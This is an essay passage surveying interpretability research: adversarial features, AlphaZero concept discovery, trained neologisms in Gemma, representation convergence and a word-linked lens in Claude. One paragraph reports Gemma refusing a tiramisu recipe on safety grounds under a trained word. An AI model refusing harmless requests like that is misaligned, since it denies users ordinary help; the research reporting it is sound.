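Nobody has completely separated the visible patterns from the invisible ones. Ilyas and colleagues also made a set of images meant to contain mainly robust features, and networks trained on it in the standard way resisted some attacks. But when Crawford and colleagues tested such a network against a stronger attack, it classified only 2.0 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained to resist attacks. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

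### Real patterns or artefacts?

A pattern that many networks use may still not be a property of the things in the photos. Researchers had mostly treated non-robust features either as noise or as real patterns in the data. Buckner adds a third possibility, *artefacts*, which are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch, although the horn doesn't change. This could mislead someone who doesn't know about the Doppler effect, but weather forecasters who understand it use the same kind of shift to measure speed.

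Another of Buckner's examples comes from Fourier analysis, which approximates a signal with a sum of waves. If the signal jumps suddenly from one level to another, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help someone distinguish the phases of the beat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake. So if "artefact" means an unwanted pattern, whether a pattern is an artefact can depend on what we want to use it for. Its origin doesn't depend on our purpose, and he thinks we need to know the origin before we can use the pattern responsibly.

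Two kinds of evidence would help show where a pattern comes from. The first is evidence that a particular choice in building a network produces it. For example, some networks that generate images used to leave a faint checkerboard in them. Researchers traced it to a setting in the layers that enlarge the image, and could then reduce or remove it. The second comes from triangulation, which Buckner takes from sociology. If several very different methods independently find the same pattern, it is less likely to be a product of any one method.

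Buckner also discusses features, described by Goh, that mix a useful visible property with a useless one that is easy to manipulate. Buckner compares them to "grue", since we could always replace them with something better. But Engstrom and colleagues have a good argument that mixtures can't explain their results. In the fixed-class experiment, the attacker could have changed only the useless part of a mixture. The new classifier would then have associated the visible part with the wrong class and failed on ordinary photos.

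### Training without labels

The four extra networks that Crawford and colleagues trained provide only a weak cross-check, because they share a design and a training method. Li, Wang and colleagues had already tried a wider range of training methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They made one set of images with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the network learned without labels by matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden parts, or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and tested it on ordinary images.

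Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieves when trained on ordinary images, and took the lowest of the four results. For CIFAR-10, this lowest score was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Similarly, adversarial examples usually fooled networks of other designs trained with labels, but seldom networks trained by another method, even when the design was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

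This is good evidence that the features depend on the training method, but weaker evidence that they aren't in the world. Keeping a pattern as faint as the second measurement in the cat and dog example would do little to help a network fill in missing parts of a photo, however well the pattern predicts the class. The result of 0.307 is also better than guessing, which would give 0.2 for a method that gets half of the ordinary images right. Li and colleagues use "real" to mean useful across many methods of learning, but a pattern that isn't real in this sense can still predict the class of new photos, as the patterns in the original experiment did.

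### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until an investigator found that he was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on cues that don't predict well in other settings. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries that a network might instead succeed by finding features that do predict well in other settings but for which no human has a concept. We would then have correct predictions without understanding what they depend on.

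Boge thinks such a network could rely on *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts of its own. These are parts of a network that play the causal role of a concept in some tasks but not in others. For example, researchers found units in an image-generating network that seemed to stand for trees, and switching them off removed trees from its pictures. But other units added meaningless greyish-violet smudges to its pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would connect beds with such smudges, so the network had probably learned only which pixels tend to occur together.

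A case from particle physics shows how the problem could arise. Researchers trained a network to recognise collisions that had produced a certain hypothetical particle. When they reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others, the network did no better than guessing. It had apparently relied on the mass, though nobody had given it that quantity directly. The researchers could discover this because physicists already had the concept of mass and knew how to control for it. If the network had relied on a quantity nobody had thought of, they wouldn't have known what to test.

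Boge discusses adversarial examples under Clever Hans rather than Actually Smart Hans, and rejects the idea that they reveal alien concepts. He argues that if a wanted man got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, we wouldn't credit the officer with an alien concept of faces. I don't find this comparison convincing, because it assumes that the change is small for the officer as well as for us. In the cat and dog example, the attacker's change was small only by our measure. Boge has better evidence in networks that misclassify images with simulated snow. Heavier snow hides more of the object but isn't generally more likely to cause a mistake, which would be odd if the network were using anything like a concept. But the Actually Smart Hans problem doesn't depend on whether we call these things concepts or proxies. Non-robust features resemble Actually Smart Hans because they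 predict the class of new photos, and Clever Hans because they break down as soon as someone manipulates them.

### Whose joints?

An adversarial bug is a real part of how one network works, so anyone who wants to predict that network's mistakes needs a term for it. But the term may not apply to another network trained on the same photos, and it is even less likely to describe anything about pandas themselves.

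Non-robust features that several networks share are present in the photos, but they may not be present in the animals. Test photos usually come from the same collection as training photos. Suppose that most of the cat photos in a collection came from a camera that left a faint trace. The trace would predict "cat" throughout the collection and fail everywhere else. This weakens the "no miracles" argument of Ayonrinde and Jaburi. A network's success on new photos may well show that something inside it corresponds to something outside it, but that could be the camera's trace rather than a feature of cats.

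Animals can also have real patterns that people cannot see. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three. Buckner points out that a patch of plumage may look dull to us but stand out to a bird choosing a mate, and that the extra colours are real patterns in the feathers. However, people may be able to detect some patterns that seem invisible to them. Buckner describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a network had given to adversarial images, and their accuracy was well above chance.

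A term for such a feature can be natural in one sense but not in another, so a demand for natural terms is incomplete until we say whether we mean natural to one network, to a collection of data, to the world, or to the world as people can grasp it. This matters for scientists who use networks to learn about something else. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that showing through a probe or an intervention that a network uses some information explains the network but may not give people a representation they can use to reason about the world. He thinks scientists have better grounds for trusting a network's representations if they build what they already know about the subject into its design.

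It also matters for people like the rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what change would have altered the decision. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that such an answer is formally equivalent to an adversarial example, since both describe a change to the input that changes the output. They hold that one of them is an explanation because of what its terms mean. The applicant knows what a higher income is and can perhaps get one, but a list of changes to the panda's pixels would mean nothing to anyone.

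## Chess concepts and new words for what machines know

If a network uses concepts that people lack, people could try to learn them. We might then not have to choose between terms that fit the network and terms that people understand. Chess is a good place to test this, since people have studied the game for centuries and computers have played it better than any human for decades.

Much of the research concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it can't have copied human concepts from human games. Its neural network rates the possible moves in a position and predicts who will win. A search then uses these estimates to choose which continuations to explore.

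### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for concepts that chess players already have. They wrote programs for 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They also used parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions, including king safety and mobility. For each concept, they trained separate linear probes for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training, using positions from human games.

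Many concepts were hard to read from the raw position or the untrained network, but became much easier to read after about 32,000 training steps, especially in the first half of the network. AlphaZero had also learned roughly what the pieces are worth. When the researchers predicted its evaluations from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece, the weight for each type approached the value that beginners learn from books.

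The matches were imperfect, and some got worse as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, became easier to read from AlphaZero's network at first and then harder. Another probe predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because another part of the program follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. If they are right, even the concept of how good a position is differs slightly between the two programs.

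For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. The later layers may be choosing a move, or they may be computing something the researchers didn't probe for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for human concepts were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations, but the lower accuracy alone doesn't establish that, since a layer near the output could have dropped information that is no longer used.

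What AlphaZero learns also varies between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two popular replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs ended with a preference of about 90 per cent for one reply, and the other two ended with a similar preference for the other. Someone who learned the opening from a single run might wrongly conclude that only one of the replies is good.

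### Extracting concepts that people lack

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find concepts that no one has defined. They write M for what machines know and H for what humans know, so M − H is what only machines know. A likely example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators and helped AlphaGo win.

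They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and assume that AlphaZero represents it as a vector in the space of a layer's activations. Their method has six steps:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other, so a concept that explains the disagreement was probably learned late in training.
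2. Run AlphaZero's search on each position, and record the line of play it chooses and some that it rejects.
3. Find a vector that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones.
4. Discard concepts that don't help to teach a weaker version of AlphaZero.
5. Discard concepts that human games already express well.
6. Turn the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

The third step is to find a vector along which the activations are higher in the chosen line than in the rejected ones at every move, or lower if the plan is to avoid something. Many vectors usually meet this condition, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

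Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a layer's two activations are (4, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 3) in a rejected one. We want the smallest vector, measured by the sum of its absolute values, whose dot product with the activations is at least 1 higher for the chosen line. That vector is (⅓, 0), which uses only the first activation. Now add a second rejected line with activations (5, 3). The old vector fails because it gives 1.33 for the chosen line and 1.67 for the new one. The smallest vector that works for both rejected lines is (0, −½), which uses only the second activation. Comparing the chosen line with more alternatives helps to rule out accidental matches, but the result still depends partly on a preference for small, sparse vectors, similar to the one built into a sparse autoencoder.

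In the fourth step, the researchers collected more positions that fit each vector and called them prototypes. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final one in these positions, trained it on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. It learned faster than when it was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, training on the prototypes also led to more improvement on random positions, so they may partly just be good training material. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

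The fifth step compares two ways of rebuilding a concept's vector. One uses the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games, and the other uses the main directions for positions from human games. The novelty score is

error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

A concept passes if this score is positive no matter how many directions the researchers use. The novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

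### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. The players first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

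| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because treating each concept as one observation gives a standard error of at least 0.3.

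Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. It had only four players, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked for less natural moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves anyway. They don't describe a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Such a group would have helped show whether the players learned the concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

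Two puzzles for one of the concepts illustrate what the players were learning. In the first, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still be better. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice beside its own king. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

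Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, or why AlphaZero would treat them as examples of the same concept. They used puzzles partly because a player can learn from examples even if nobody can put the idea into words.

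### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will eventually need new words for what machines know. They assume that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" because they would otherwise have to explain the same patterns again and again. We should likewise expect to need new words, or *neologisms*, to talk about the patterns that AlphaZero uses.

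A good neologism needs a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never be useful because it is too specific, while "thing" is so general that it conveys very little. A complete description of a network's weights is also too specific, and a test of only the network's outputs is too general. Hewitt and colleagues think words for machine concepts should fall somewhere between these extremes.

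New words might also discourage people from assuming that a network shares their concepts. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would name its concept something like "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words even if we can describe anything new by combining old ones, because long descriptions are hard to reuse. If English had no word for "house", we could still describe one, but we couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to shorten a description once we have it, but it doesn't help us work out what the description should be, which is harder. Hewitt and colleagues agree that having a word for a concept doesn't mean that we understand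 it.

They also reject the idea that a complete map of a network's circuits would make new words unnecessary. Biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works. They disagree with people who expect networks to adopt human concepts as they improve, arguing that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

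### Training a new word into a model

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding before its first layer. To add a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one new embedding and freeze the rest of the model. They write prompts that contain the word and pair each prompt with a response they want and one they don't. Training adjusts the new embedding so that the model gives more probability to the first response and less to the second. The model behaves exactly as before on text without the new word.

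The researchers first tried a new word for length. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, usually did not follow instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". They replaced "ensure" with the new word and trained its embedding on 700 instructions, using answers of the right length from a larger model. On new instructions, none of the original model's answers met the length limits, but many did with the new word.

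The second experiment was about variety. The researchers asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9 and counted how many attempts it needed to find the right one. Random guessing succeeds within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time, because

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69

The original model nearly always guessed 5 or 7. Even with 100 attempts, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly, close to the two in nine it would have if it guessed only those two numbers. A new word trained on varied answers to other questions made its guesses much more diverse and greatly improved its chances.

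In both experiments, the concept came from people and the model learned a word for it. In a third, it came from the model. The researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this new sense. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe, citing safety. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma had scored lowest. But the difference was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

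### Models that describe their new words

In these experiments, people had to guess what a new word meant from the answers it produced. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead asked the model for synonyms of each new word or had it answer questions about the word. They had trained words for seven simple concepts into a newer Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, using examples of the behaviour each word stood for but no description of it.

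To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the behaviour it produced. On their scale, 0 per cent is the model's normal behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the training examples. Here are some of the results:

| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
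| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked surprisingly well, except for the word that made the model say "like" more often. Single synonyms were much weaker.

One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65 per cent of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it shortens the models' answers even though people wouldn't read it as a request for brevity. Both models come from Google, so the effect may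 reflect something in their shared training that is absent from other companies' models.

A description can also pass the test and still be misleading. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing truncated sentences, missing words or random characters. Such answers would usually be wrong, so the description could score well, but it leaves out confident false statements, which are also wrong. Passing the test shows that a description produces the intended behaviour, but doesn't establish that it correctly states what the new word means to the model.

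### Alien concepts and Explanatory Optimism

New words may not be enough to explain some machine concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw two overlapping circles, one for a machine's concepts and one for a person's. People can use the shared concepts in the overlap to understand the machine straight away. They could learn some of the machine-only concepts with effort and a good explanation, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, might be impossible to translate into anything a person could understand. If a network's behaviour depended heavily on alien concepts, researchers could find the right components by reverse engineering and still not understand the network.

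Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions let people take as long as they need and use notes, tools and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs at least the weak version, and they hope interpretability could turn any machine knowledge into human knowledge.

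They prove neither version and say that they give no arguments for the principle's truth. They ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

The main gap is that they don't define the explanatory complexity class. If it means the systems that people can understand, the strong principle is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any particular network. If it means something else, we need a way to check whether a network belongs to the class without first trying to understand the network.

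Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. The comparison is suggestive, but simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. With enough paper, a person could work through every multiplication in a language model and get its answer without learning why the answer was right. An argument for the principle would have to show that a short, illuminating explanation also exists.

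The weak version is easier to believe, but it might not be enough for every purpose. If people could understand 95 per cent of what a network does, the rest might be minor exceptions, or it might include a rare behaviour that a safety researcher needed to predict. How much this matters depends on what "important" means, which the principle also does not define.

The chess study supports the more modest claim that people can learn at least some concepts that human games don't express well. We can't infer how many from the study, because the researchers kept only concepts that had already helped to teach a weaker version of AlphaZero. The high share of discarded concepts also doesn't show that most were alien, since some may have applied to just one position or been familiar ideas that the weaker version already knew.

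### Control, understanding and the network's own parts

New words can let people control a model without understanding how they work. Someone who knows that "lack" shortens Gemma's answers can use the word without knowing why it has that effect. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim judge a word by whether it lets people communicate something useful, such as a request for better answers, and they say that neologisms don't solve the problem of faithfulness. The communication is also still one-sided, because in both sets of experiments the models could respond to the new words but the researchers prevented them from writing any.

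It's also unclear what we can learn about the network's own divisions from a trained word. The researchers added the embedding to the original network. It may work by activating directions that the network already uses, but they would have to look for those directions and intervene on them to find out. The training seems able to accommodate many concepts that people choose. In the follow-up, the researchers took five concepts from an existing benchmark, including islands, payments and forms of the word "write", and for four of them the new word worked about as well as a written description. So a model's ability to learn a word is weak evidence that the concept was already one of its own.

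A grandmaster who has studied the chess puzzles may look for quiet moves that provoke a weakness, and find the same move as AlphaZero by ordinary human calculation. What the grandmaster has learned is true and useful in chess, but it may not match any part of AlphaZero. The players saw only positions and good moves, not the vectors, and those moves came from the network and the search together. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, a player's new concept could be behaviourally faithful on these puzzles without being explanatorily faithful.

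The two filters also fail to show that AlphaZero uses the vector to choose its moves. Teaching another version of AlphaZero shows that the prototypes are useful examples, and the novelty score shows that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) separates three tasks that researchers have to do: locate a concept, verify that it influences the model's behaviour, and translate it into a form people can understand.

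One could test whether the concept with the two puzzles influences AlphaZero's play by removing its vector from the network's activations and checking whether AlphaZero stops choosing plans that fit the concept while still playing well elsewhere. One could then write down what the grandmaster had learned, use it to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions, and see whether the predictions fail in the same positions where removing the vector changes the move. If they do, that would be good evidence that the grandmaster and the network share a concept.

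Even then, somebody has to decide which machine concepts deserve a word. The grandmasters had time for only 13, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want words that people will reuse. Which words people reuse depends on what they are trying to do. A pluralist such as Williams would expect this, and a realist can accept it as long as the words people choose to learn correspond to concepts that the network really has.

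## Whether networks come to share human concepts by themselves

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow as networks become more capable, but other researchers expect it to close. If a network's own components turned out to be human concepts, researchers would not have to choose between terms that fit the network and terms that people understand, and they would not need a conjecture like Explanatory Optimism.

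### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Photographs and text record the same events, so networks trained on either should come to represent those events in similar ways as they improve. The name likens the photographs and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there see of real things.

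Two networks may have layers of different sizes, so we can't compare their activations number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared each item's neighbours, the other items with the closest activation vectors. Suppose we give a set of photos to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For a photo of a beagle, the three nearest neighbours in the vision model might be a poodle, a fox and a wolf. For its caption, the nearest neighbours in the language model might be the poodle, the fox and a cat. Two of the three neighbours match, so this item scores 0.67. The score for the two models is the average over all items.

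Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on about a thousand captioned images, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, while chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and full agreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

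"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to become more alike. Fewer representations will suit a network that has to do many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find a good one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The third reason resembles Sider's rule that we should choose the theory and terms that are simplest together, except that here the selection happens through training. It supports the prediction only if the bias towards simplicity leads networks to represent the structure of the world rather than reflect quirks of their design.

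### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the world. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world allows short summaries that keep nearly everything useful for prediction, that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries, and that these correspond to the concepts people use. His example is a gas, whose molecules collide so often that information about where each one started soon becomes useless. After that, only the energy, the volume and the number of particles help predict the gas. Because this is a fact about the gas, it should hold whether the predictor is a human, an alien or a neural network.

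Wentworth's work makes the idea precise with *natural latents*. If we divide some data into parts, a natural latent is a variable that we can work out from any single part (redundancy) and that, once known, leaves each part barely able to help us predict the others (mediation). For example, suppose someone tosses a bent coin a thousand times, and we know only that it lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. We divide the tosses into two batches of 500. The coin's bias is a natural latent, because we can work it out almost for certain from either batch, and once we know it, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. The exact number of heads in all thousand tosses isn't a natural latent, because we can't work it out from a single batch.

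Two learners should agree on a natural latent. Suppose Ann's variable meets the first condition, so once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. Suppose Bob's variable meets the second condition, so we can work it out from either batch alone. If Ann's variable didn't determine Bob's, we could know Ann's and still learn Bob's from the first batch. That would give us new information about the second batch, since it determines Bob's variable too. The first condition rules this out, so Ann's variable must determine Bob's. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and anyone can translate between them.

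This is a good reason to expect agreement wherever natural latents exist, but it doesn't show how often they exist. What counts as a natural latent also depends on how we divide the data. If we treat every toss as a separate part, the coin's bias no longer qualifies, because one toss reveals very little about it. Similarly, the best summary of a gas depends on the gas, on what a learner can measure, and on how far ahead it needs to predict. Predicting the next collision requires knowing where the molecules are, and a physicist who can distinguish two kinds of molecule may need more numbers than one who can't.

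### What a similarity score measures

Two networks can have a perfect score for shared neighbours and still have different components. In the two-neuron network, turning the axes by 45 degrees replaced x and y with p and q but left all the distances between points unchanged. Each point would therefore have the same neighbours whether a network computed with x and y or with p and q. The score can show that two networks treat the same things as similar, but it can't settle the dispute over terms, which is about the components each network uses to represent those things.

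The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, image and text networks still placed the same items near each other, but the apparent convergence in their overall geometry largely disappeared.

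Measures that compare neurons one by one can make networks look less alike than they are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trace this to superposition, in which one neuron helps represent several features. Suppose two networks represent the same four independent features with two neurons each. In the first network, one neuron adds features 1 and 2, and the other adds 3 and 4. In the second, one adds 2 and 3, and the other adds 4 and 1. Any neuron from the first network then shares one feature with any neuron from the second, so their correlation is 0.5. The networks score 0.5 out of 1, although they represent the same features.

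Longon and colleagues trained pairs of tiny networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random seeds, but they combined their shared features in different ways. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared dictionary entries instead of neurons. This raised the agreement sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, bringing it close to 1 with 32. It lowered the agreement for networks with eight neurons, perhaps because each had room for only a few features and the two had learned different ones.

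Longon and colleagues found similar increases in the deep layers of image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They also compared classifiers with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and agreement again rose when they used the classifier's dictionary entries. So earlier comparisons of neurons may well have understated how much networks have in common with each other and with brains.

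However, a low score between two networks may reflect the autoencoders' dictionaries rather than the networks themselves. When Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries on the same layer of the same network, fewer than half of the entries matched. Longon and colleagues also prove that separating the features can raise the score to 1, but the proof assumes that both networks represent the same features.

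### Why networks might agree

The networks in these studies learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Their agreement may reflect those choices as much as the structure of the world.

Networks seem more likely to learn some human concepts by themselves than others. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported similar edge and curve detectors in several image classifiers. They suspected that many features are universal, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Edges efficiently describe a small patch of almost any photo, so it isn't surprising that different networks learn to detect them. A dog detector probably depends more than an edge detector does on which dogs people photographed and from what angle.

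Training networks on more varied data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, should reduce these differences. A defender of convergence can argue that it will eliminate them, but people also designed the instruments that produce such data and decided what was worth recording.

If a network shares human concepts, human words will describe it correctly, even if it learned those concepts only because people wrote its training data. But why it shares them matters for predicting whether later networks' concepts will also match ours. A system that learns from human text has to model what people write about, while a system like AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, doesn't. If the human data explain the match, we should expect less of it in networks that learn mostly from their own experience.

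Networks can also converge on concepts that people don't share. Networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn to represent numbers as points on circles, while people add digit by digit. Separately trained image classifiers can rely on the same faint patterns, which people don't notice. Even when a concept isn't a human one, convergence makes it more useful to researchers because they can use one term for many networks.

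Hu and colleagues tested agreement with human concepts more directly by comparing the dictionary entries of their sparse autoencoders with the small units of meaning in HowNet, which records the words that contain each unit. For each unit, they looked for the entry, or the combination of entries from different layers, that was active on the same words. They scored a match by F1, which combines the share of the entry's words that belong to the unit with the share of the unit's words that the entry covers. If a unit covered 100 words and an entry was active on 20 of them and no others, the F1 would be 0.33. Five such entries, each covering a different 20 words, would together reach 1.

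In three language models, only about 1 per cent of the units matched a single entry, and most needed more than six. Units that covered more words tended to need more entries. A search over combinations can hardly do worse than a search over single entries, so some of the improvement from combining entries was inevitable. Still, if human concepts were the basic parts of these models, we would expect far more units to match a single entry.

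### Directions linked to words

The best evidence that human words can describe part of a network's computation comes from a study of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a direction at each layer for every word in the model's vocabulary. (The vocabulary also contains pieces of words, which get directions too.)

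To find these directions, they measured how a tiny change in a layer's activations would affect the model's final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the effects over a thousand short texts. If h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, z is the vector at the final layer, and W is the matrix that turns z into a score for each word, then

J = average of ∂z/∂h

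and each row of the matrix WJ is the direction for one word. To read an activation vector, the researchers measure it along all these directions and list the words with the highest scores. They call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

In a single text, an activation might make "Paris" more likely only because of a question in that text. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects that hold across them, so the direction represents a word that the model would tend to produce in a suitable context, even if no such context comes up.

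In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation values along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated concept for another of the same type produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

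Exchanging the concepts worked in clearly earlier layers than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to find the animal first and then use it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" just contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether word-linked directions are special, or whether any direction that carries the same information would do. They derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, and split it into a part built from a few word-linked directions and a remainder. The word-linked part accounted for only about 6 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. They then exchanged concepts along one part at a time. In the first task, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and an exchange succeeded if the new item became one of the model's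 five likeliest answers. In the second, the model had to answer questions like the one about the spider, and the new answer had to become the likeliest:

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word-linked part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-linked part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder had its effect mostly by changing the word-linked part in later layers. Most of the representation's effect on these tasks therefore came through a small part of it.

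The model also used the same directions to answer different questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across four kinds of concept, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 cases. They worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match those for number words.

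### What the words leave out

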